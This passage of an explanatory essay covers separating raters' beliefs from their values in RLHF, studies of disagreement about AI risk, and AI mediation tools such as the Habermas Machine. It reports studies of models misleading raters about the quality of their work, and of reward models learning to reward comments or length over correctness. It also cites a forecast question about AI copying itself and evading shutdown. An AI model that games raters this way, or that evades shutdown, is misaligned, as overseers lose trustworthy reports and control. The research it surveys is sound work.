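Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 88%. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, and the developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Some methods skip the separate reward model but make the same assumptions about how people choose, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs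 in RLHF*.

Suppose a rater, Erik, cares only about whether code works. Working code is worth 4 to him and broken code is worth 0. He compares two programs without time to run them. One has neat comments explaining each step, so he gives it a 0.9 chance of working. The other has no comments, and he gives it 0.4. His expected utilities are 3.6 and 1.6, so under the formula he picks the commented program 88% of the time. In fact, only the uncommented program works.

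With enough labels like Erik's, the reward model will score the commented program 2 points higher. It would give the same scores if Erik knew what both programs did and simply liked comments. Training the reward model therefore turns his mistake about the code into a preference for comments, and a language model trained on these scores will learn to add comments whether or not the code runs.

Models can mislead real raters about the quality of their work. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which people who had too little time or skill to check models' answers and programs properly thought the models had done better than they really had.

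### Why more choices don't separate beliefs from values

Suppose a homeowner is indifferent between a ticket that pays 10 dollars if his street floods this year and one that pays 10 dollars if it stays dry. He may think the two outcomes are equally likely. Or he may think the chance of a flood is only 0.2, but value money four times as much in a flood because he would have so much to replace. He would be indifferent in that case too, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

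The same trick works for any probabilities. Let $P(s)$ be a person's probability for state $s$, and $u_s(x)$ the utility of outcome $x$ in that state. Pick any other probabilities $Q(s)$, as long as neither set gives any state a zero chance, and rescale the utilities:

$$\tilde u_s(x)=\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u_s(x)$$

Then $Q(s)\,\tilde u_s(x)=P(s)\,u_s(x)$ in every state, so every option keeps its expected utility and every choice stays the same. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) gives this rescaling for two states, and *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) extends it to any finite number of states. For the homeowner, lowering the probability of a flood from 0.5 to 0.2 changes the utility of the prize from 1 in both states to 2.5 in a flood and 0.625 without one, a ratio of four.

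Savage's theorem doesn't rule this out, even though it gives each person a single probability function. His axioms only require the homeowner to rank prizes in the same order whether or not it floods, which he does if he always prefers 20 dollars to 10. Money can still matter more to him in one state than in the other. The probabilities are unique only if we also assume that the same prize has the same utility in every state, and no bet can confirm that. The economist Robert Aumann discussed the difficulty with Savage in letters. According to Tsakas, Savage admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it" for lack of a better solution.

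The ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict the homeowner's bets, because both explanations give the same predictions. Similarly, a reward model can predict raters' labels very well while being wrong about what the raters want. The error matters once the facts become known, for example when users run the code.

Paying the homeowner for an accurate forecast doesn't solve the problem, because a payment that depends on whether it floods is another bet. Suppose he thinks a flood has a 0.2 chance and values the payment four times as much if there is one. A payment rule that would get honest answers from someone with no stake in the outcome would lead him to report 0.5. Tsakas points out that the same effect could explain why Democrats and Republicans report such different election odds, even when researchers pay them for accuracy. Their beliefs may be closer together than their reports.

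Tsakas's later paper gets around this by asking about something else. A woman's husband is paralyzed and may recover. Money is worth more to her if he does, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal her beliefs. But suppose he is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care whether he took the drug or a placebo, so she can answer questions about that without a stake. She says the chance that he got the drug is 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he doesn't. If $p$ is her probability that he recovers, these answers must average to the known 50%:

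$$0.80\,p+0.40\,(1-p)=0.50$$

So $p$ is 0.25. He recovers in a quarter of cases, and he had the placebo in a fifth of those, so he both has the placebo and recovers in 0.05 of all cases. Since half of all patients get the placebo, her probability of recovery without the drug is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10.

The method is sensitive to errors in the answers. If she had said 0.45 instead of 0.40, the result would have been about 0.06. It also assumes things her choices can't confirm, such as that she accepts the 50% figure. *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) argues that any complete solution to the problem needs preferences that extend beyond choices. For a reward model, this means collecting more labels of the same kind won't be enough.

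### Raters who make mistakes in choosing

The homeowner follows expected utility, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what an observer can infer without assuming that people choose well. They split behavior into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because for any behavior there is a possible planner that produces it regardless of what the person wants.

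Erik's labels therefore fit a man who wants working code and misjudges it, a man who likes comments, and a man who hates comments and always picks the output he likes least. The third explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations gives us little reason to reject it, since a short instruction can turn the second explanation into the third by reversing both what the man wants and how he chooses. Other useless explanations, such as that Erik's only goal is to do exactly what he does, are even simpler than a realistic account of human wants and biases. These arguments are partly informal, because how complicated an explanation is depends on the programming language used to write it down.

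"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that inferring people's preferences from their behavior requires "normative assumptions" about what they want or what mistakes they make, which can't be learned from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The standard reward model assumes that raters make random errors but usually pick the better output. This assumption is reasonable when raters judge a poem, but much less so when they guess whether code works.

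### Beliefs about what the model can do

Dandekar and colleagues study a different kind of belief, which is what raters think the system in training can do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who watches it drive the cliff road perfectly may prefer that route. A car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives less well than the rater expects.

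Their preference model has the same form as the formula above, but each action's score depends on how well things would turn out if the system then behaved as the rater expects. The ideal beliefs are those that produce labels leading to the best system that training can achieve, which may be far from perfect. Suppose a rater's estimate of an action's value in some situation is off by $\delta$ from the ideal. Let $J^*$ be the expected total reward of the best achievable system and $J_\delta$ that of the system trained on this rater's labels. The theorem is

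$$J_\delta\;\ge\;J^*-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most 10. That is the worst case, in which the system is always in the situation the rater misjudged. If that situation made up 1% of its discounted time, the limit would be 0.1. An error too small to change which action the rater prefers costs nothing.

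The theorem assumes that raters never choose at random and that the system learns each situation separately. A language model doesn't learn each situation separately, so a rater's mistake about one kind of request could affect how the model handles others.

In the synthetic experiments, a simulated agent crossed a grid of 49 squares with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200 each. The agent made some of its moves at random. A simulated rater knew the rewards but could be wrong about how often the agent moved at random. The table gives the average return after training.

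| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. Raters who overestimated a clumsy agent taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. But when the agent made 10% of its moves at random, a rater who thought it made none did twice as well as one who knew the truth. Larger errors in belief also didn't always lead to worse results, so the experiment supports accurate beliefs as a rule of thumb at best.

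For the human study, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some first saw a video of the car driving well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Each person then judged 15 pairs of clips that all showed legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each.

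The crash video lowered people's confidence in the car's safety, as rated by GPT-4 from their comments on what skills the car still needed. People who saw the crash also preferred cautious driving more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the other person is. The control group did not differ significantly from either group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

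The video may have changed people's values as well as their beliefs. Watching a crash could make them care more about avoiding one, even if they thought it no more likely, and this would affect their labels in the same way as a change in beliefs. The comments about the car's skills show that beliefs changed, but don't rule out a change in values. The researchers also didn't train a driving system on these labels, so the study doesn't show whether correcting raters' beliefs would produce a better one.

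Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the current system does before asking for labels. They warn that a developer could choose misleading examples to get the labels it wants.

### What people say they want and what they reward

Another approach is to ask people directly what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared stated priorities with ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The dataset covers 1,396 people, who said how important seven qualities, such as factuality or safety, were to them in an AI's answers. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100.

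Answer length, which the survey didn't cover, had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference (0.05 points), although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

People also thought longer answers were more factual and informative. Someone who rewards length may therefore enjoy detail, or may want facts and take length as a sign of them, just as Erik took comments as a sign of working code. Nobody checked the answers independently, so Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the longer ones were more accurate. They interpret their results using a theory of judgment from Kenneth Hammond, the psychologist who worked on the Denver bullets. In this theory, people use cues to infer qualities they can't observe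 directly, such as accuracy.

Whether people's ratings matched their stated priorities depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When they measured it from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content, stated priorities had almost no relation to ratings. They then measured it by other participants' opinions of the model that wrote each answer. People who gave a quality higher priority gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, and this link disappeared when the researchers matched priorities with the wrong qualities. So people may sincerely reward answers they perceive as factual, while a reward model that sees only the text learns to reward length. This explanation is tentative because the study had only 21 models, and those that people rated highly on one quality tended to do well on all of them.

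Specific requests better indicated how much weight people gave to length. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave it less. An increase of one standard deviation in such requests, relative to requests for longer answers, lowered the effect of length by 0.78 points, about a seventh of the average effect. This figure is rough because the researchers' software detected only about a fifth of these requests.

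Knowing people's stated priorities and written requests barely helped predict what a particular person would choose. A model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and adding written requests raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better model that still treated everyone alike raised it by 1.11 points. People typically had only six conversations, too few to estimate anyone's tastes reliably.

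### Modeling what the rater believes

If developers knew what Erik believed, they could work out what he wanted. Lang and Forré develop this idea mathematically. They describe each output by a list of features, such as whether the code works and whether it has comments. Write $a_k$ for how much of feature $k$ an output really has, $b_k$ for how much the rater believes it has, and $R_k$ for what the feature is worth to the rater. Then

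$$\text{feedback}=\sum_k b_k R_k,\qquad \text{actual value}=\sum_k a_k R_k$$

Suppose Erik reports expected utilities of 3.6 for the commented program and 1.6 for the plain one. He believes the plain program has a 0.4 chance of working, so $0.4\,R_{\text{works}}=1.6$ and working code must be worth 4 to him. He gives the commented program a 0.9 chance, so $0.9\times 4+R_{\text{comments}}=3.6$ and comments must be worth nothing. The developers can now score the programs by what they actually do, which gives the plain one 4 and the commented one 0.

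If they wrongly assume that Erik knows which program works, they infer different values from the same feedback. Working code appears to be worth 1.6 and comments 3.6, so the broken program scores higher.

Even a correct model of Erik's beliefs may not be enough to infer his preferences from his ratings. If his confidence that code works always rose in exact proportion to the number of comments, every rating would fit both a desire for working code and a liking for comments. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum (negative weights are allowed) of what the rater believes about the outputs he has seen. In practice, raters need to see varied examples, including uncommented code they are confident works.

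The basic method assumes developers know which features matter to the rater, how much of each feature every output has, and what the rater believes. It also assumes that values add up across features, which was not true of the Tribes' view of killing trout. Mistakes about the rater's beliefs can distort the estimate of the rater's values. If the developers think Erik gives the plain program a 0.8 chance instead of 0.4, working code appears to be worth 2 and comments 1.8, so the two programs nearly tie.

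Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model can be enough if its features can be translated into the rater's in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from an existing AI model, but have not tested this.

### When to ask raters what they believe

Erik's developers can run the code and show him the results before he chooses, so they don't need his probabilities. If he then switches to the plain program, his earlier label was based on a mistake, and if he still wants the commented one, he likes comments. Showing him the results also avoids the identification problem, because it changes his beliefs in a known way and presumably leaves his values unchanged.

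Asking for probabilities is more useful when checking every output would be too slow or expensive. Developers could ask raters how likely each program is to work and then test a sample. Suppose commented programs that raters gave a 90% chance of working actually work 50% of the time, and plain ones they gave a 40% chance work 70% of the time. With Erik's values, the expected utility falls from 3.6 to 2.0 for commented programs and rises from 1.6 to 2.8 for plain ones, which reverses the preference. The developers could then correct similar labels without testing every program. When they train a model for several stakeholders, they could also check whether conflicting labels come from different forecasts or different tastes.

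The question has to be a factual one with a definite answer, such as "How likely is this program to pass these tests?" Asking "How helpful is this program?" would mix beliefs and values again. Developers should ask the question before the rater chooses a response, because someone who has just chosen may adjust the probability to justify the choice. In PRISM, people gave their reasons only after the whole conversation, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been rationalizing.

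Raters also need to have little stake in the answer. Someone judging a stranger's program has hardly any reason to misreport its chances of success, but a campaigner judging an AI's answer about gun laws might give estimates that suit the policy they already favor, as RAND's experts may have done.

For some outputs, asking people about their beliefs would add almost no information to their preference labels. For example, a person who prefers the shorter of two birthday poems has read both in full, and no later test will show that she was wrong about which she liked.

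## Finding the source of disagreement about AI risk

No test can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, the way running a program can show whether a rater judged it correctly, and well-informed people give estimates that differ more than a hundredfold. Researchers have tried two ways to explain the gap, and an assistant could use either. It could ask both sides for their probabilities, or it could read what they have already said and look for the point where their arguments diverge.

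### Asking both sides

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which also led to a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". Nine of the 11 "skeptics" were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organizers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

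All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online, and held regular video calls in which a skeptic and a concerned participant each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

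| Probability of catastrophe | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, not to anything a skeptic had told them. So two months of argument changed people's minds very little. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents report somewhat more change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and the rest said it was complicated.

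The two groups don't seem to disagree mainly because they misunderstand each other. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group did list the skeptics' corresponding argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

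### Scoring cruxes

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a party's view of the main dispute. They and the researchers proposed about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each, nearly all about events by 2030. For each question, a participant gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers then calculated what the participant's probability of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

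One score measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Write $C$ for the event, $U$ for the catastrophe, and $H(p)$ for the uncertainty in a probability $p$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and largest at 1/2:

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

$$\text{score}=\frac{H(P(U))-P(C)\,H(P(U|C))-P(\bar C)\,H(P(U|\bar C))}{H(P(U))}$$

A question scores 100% if its answer is as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, Alice puts the risk at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her risk estimate to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. The question of whether AI will show this ability scores only 2.1%, which is similar to the scores of the concerned group's best questions.

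Rosenberg and colleagues call this measure "value of information", by which they mean how far an answer would move a belief, whether or not it would change a choice. In decision analysis, the same term means how much an answer would improve a choice. One skeptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both figures "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". For someone who thinks this, learning which figure is right has no value for choosing a policy.

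The table lists some of the questions, with the concerned group's median first and the skeptics' second. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.1% |
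| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | 32.4%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 16.7%, 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.2% | 18.9%, 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25%, 10% | 25%, 0.1% | 25%, 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't help locate the disagreement. An assistant that asked people what would change their minds might learn only whom they trust.

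### How much would the best crux help?

A second score measures how much closer two people would be, on average, once they knew the answer to a question. The best question was the first in the table, about what evaluators will find. It was the most helpful for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The pair with the median score were Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both pseudonyms).

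| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two chances into one, 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

$$0.222\times 30.3+0.778\times 19.2\approx 21.7$$

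This is 1 point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report the reduction as 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

Even this small gain depends on whose forecast of the evaluators' findings we use. With Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own probability to fall without contradicting herself. With Blake's 15%, it drops to 20.9. The expected narrowing therefore comes entirely from the possibility that Yael is overestimating the chance that evaluators will find these abilities. If they do find them, the gap in percentage points grows.

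Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. Several cruxes together might also explain much more of the disagreement than any one alone, but the participants didn't forecast combinations of events. Each group had only 11 people, so most of the rankings are uncertain too.

Other answers would drive the groups further apart. If the five safety researchers didn't become less worried, the concerned group would worry more, but the typical skeptic's level of concern wouldn't change. Participants also disagreed about how likely an economic boom was and what it would mean for AI risk. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, while the skeptics' was 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought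 such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

### Timing, evidence and values

The groups were much closer on the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. They also gave similar odds, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being within a thousand years. But the concerned group put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 35%, and the skeptics put it at 7.6%. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while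 the skeptics' was 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the remaining disagreement to worldview. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects too. Another suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent to cite.

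These are differences in how people judge evidence, not in what they want. The study collected forecasts of probabilities and dates, which couldn't directly reveal a difference in values. Values could easily matter here, because two people who agreed on the chance of disaster in every century would still want different policies if one cared much less about the year 2600.

### What has happened since

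The question about evaluators stays open until the end of 2030, but AI has already advanced faster than the skeptics expected. All 11 skeptics took part in the institute's 2022 tournament. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters in that tournament had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had since occurred. They predicted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

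This is serious evidence against the skeptics' judgment about timing, which was central to their case. Yet by their own figures, it should hardly change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One of the 33 quick questions was about AI solving new mathematical problems, and AI has since solved some famous ones. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's estimate was slightly *lower* if it happened. People may not react to events as they predicted, and only a new survey of the same participants could show whether they have.

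### Reading the arguments instead

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in existing interviews instead of questioning people themselves. They used language models to analyze 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their answers with the source and produced the final version.

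The models summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. From the summaries they extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the conflicting premises. Finally, they separated root conflicts from those that would disappear if another conflict were settled.

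The table shows each type's share of root conflicts in three debates, with that type's share of all premises in brackets.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Current fact | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Value judgment | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

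Conflicts over definitions make up the rest. The 33% covers all value conflicts about relationships, not only root ones, and isn't significantly higher than the 26% in brackets. Value judgments were never the largest source of conflict, though they came fairly close in the debate about relationships.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. By contrast, Eugenia Kuyda and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagree about AI companions only because their values differ. Huberman doesn't dispute the reductions in loneliness that Kuyda reports, but he thinks contact with other people is better.

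Many people who seemed to disagree weren't contradicting each other. One person could consistently hold both conclusions in 18% of the pairs about existential risk, but in 74% of those about relationships. An assistant should probably check first whether people actually disagree. In the power line dispute, for example, the referee found that one expert did not hold the view his critics were attacking.

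### How reliable is the classification?

To check the extracted arguments, two doctoral students worked through 30 summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. In the first round, at least one of them had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. After the researchers improved the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 and found nothing invented. But the second round used the same 30 summaries, and judging a finished answer is easier than producing the same one independently. The students checked only the extraction. For the later steps, including sorting conflicts into types, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed, but agreement doesn't show that the models were right.

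One objection is that transcripts will understate the importance of people's values, because people often leave them unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that their system fills in missing premises by assuming that the speaker's argument is coherent, and that 42.5% of the value judgments it found were unstated. They add that the Forecasting Research Institute's study, which gave participants months to reveal values they had left unstated, also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs.

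The second reply is weak, because a study built around probabilities was likely to find differences in probabilities. The first is better, but it recovers only the values an argument depends on, which may not be all the speaker's values, and it can't recover how strongly the speaker holds them. Anna and Ben would both say that outbreaks and damage to the wetland are bad. A system comparing their statements would find no conflict of values, even though their loss ratios of 20 and 2 kept them in disagreement when they swapped probabilities. LeCun and Yampolskiy could likewise agree that extinction is unacceptable and still differ greatly in how much progress they would give up to make it less likely.

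Counting conflicts has a similar weakness. Even if nine of ten root conflicts are about facts, the tenth may be enough to keep two people disagreeing. The count also depends on the topic. Many of the conclusions are themselves predictions, so naturally the conflicts behind them are mostly about what will happen. A debate over whether governments should pause AI development might involve quite a different mix of conflicts.

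### Can a model name the cruxes?

An assistant could skip the analysis and ask a model which questions a dispute depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested something close to this with models' own forecasts. They had models forecast each of 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus many times. They defined a crux as a question on which a model's separate forecasts took different sides and whose answer could have changed the conclusion, then checked whether models could name these questions in advance.

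For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model suggested asking whether free throws would be decisive. One question its forecasts actually differed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. To measure how well the predicted cruxes matched the actual ones, the researchers pooled them, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. They compared this count with the count after randomly shuffling the "predicted" and "actual" labels.

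| | Groups containing both kinds | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The models' predictions matched less often than they would have with randomly relabelled questions. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the basketball gap by about a third. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better, but missed many that appeared only when the researchers compared several forecasts.

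This result is less damning than it sounds. If an airline is short of cash in every forecast, its cash position isn't a crux by this definition, even though anyone wondering whether the airline will go bankrupt should ask about it. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally and didn't test whether the missed ones would have changed the forecast much. Most of the models they tested were small, and none was analyzing a dispute between people. They mention another test, CruxBench, which scores a model's chosen question by how much the answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random.

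### Starting from worldviews

*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts from political worldviews instead of forecasts. A user enters an argument, such as a case for a universal basic income, and chooses up to three of six worldviews, including libertarian, communist and religious-conservative. Each worldview has a written profile of its values, definitions and principles. A language model works out how someone with each profile would respond, then sorts the differences into conflicting values, different definitions, different assumptions, and shared values ranked differently.

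Stieger and colleagues report that a large language model identified the claims in a text with about 95% accuracy, and a smaller local model with 75% to 80%. They did not test whether their tool explains disagreements correctly, which they left for future work. Instead, three philosophy students and 52 other participants rated the tool, and the larger group gave it 4.07 out of 5 for how well they understood its analysis of differences. The tool's profiles are less reliable, since their scores on 16 ideological dimensions correlated only weakly (0.33) with the students' ratings, and the students often disagreed sharply with each other.

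TruthSplit keeps an argument's stated premises the same for every worldview, so it will tend to trace disagreement to values, just as a study of probabilities tends to trace it to beliefs. Its profiles also describe types of people rather than individuals, so an assistant would be wrong to assume that a libertarian user holds every view in the libertarian profile.

### What asking and reading both leave out

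Asking people took months and covered only 22 of them, but it produced numbers that others can check for consistency and compare with events. It also showed how people expected to react to new evidence, which transcripts rarely show. Reading transcripts covers hundreds of speakers without requiring them to take part, and it can pick up disagreements about definitions that answers to a forecasting question don't reveal. But it can't establish how confident anyone is, or whether a stated reason is the real one.

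Neither method shows why people hold their beliefs. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that safety researchers have a personal stake in the answer, because if the danger is real, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters have less to lose by changing their minds, though they may also dislike admitting an error.

The other missing quantity is how much people would sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose a policy would remove the risk completely. The rule from the wetland example implies that a person who accepts the concerned group's 20% should support the policy if they think the catastrophe is more than 5 times as bad as the policy's downsides. At the skeptics' 0.12%, the threshold rises to about 830 times. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad should support the policy at either probability, and someone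 who thinks it is 3 times as bad should oppose it at either. The dispute over the probability changes the decision only for people between the two thresholds, and neither the forecasts nor the transcripts show how many people are in that range.

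## Assistants that write for or mediate among several people

The studies of disagreement about AI risk were meant to explain it, and most of their participants never had to agree on anything. Some assistants, however, draft a statement that a whole group can accept, or suggest a settlement between two people in a dispute. They first have to learn something about each person, usually by collecting opinions or rankings and rarely probabilities.

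### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-tested of these systems, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The system then counts the predicted rankings as votes, using a method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

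The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants vote again.

The trials involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one trial with 75 groups, the researchers made one member of each group a mediator and promised that person a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter, averaging 105 words against the machine's 126, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

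Groups also became less divided. The gap between the share of members on the larger side of an issue and the share on the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves this gap by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups converged about as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

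### What a group statement can hide

Participants usually wrote both a position and a reason for it, and the Habermas Machine takes the whole paragraph as input. To predict their votes, a model estimates which drafts they will like. It can do this without identifying whether they would like a draft because of what they expect to happen or because of what they care about.

Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Some participants may have come to believe that prison does little to prevent crime, while others may have started to care more about prisoners, but agreement ratings don't distinguish between these changes. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their AI mediator does not check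 facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

Searching for a statement that people will endorse can also favor ambiguous statements. In Mongin's example, some people want a bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, and others because they expect it to leave that way of life unchanged. Both could endorse a statement supporting the bridge "in view of its likely effect on our way of life". Tessler and colleagues reply to a broader worry about consensus by saying that a statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process. This is a good defense of a statement that sets out both expectations, but not of one that hides them. Drawing on the system's critics, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents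 their contributions.

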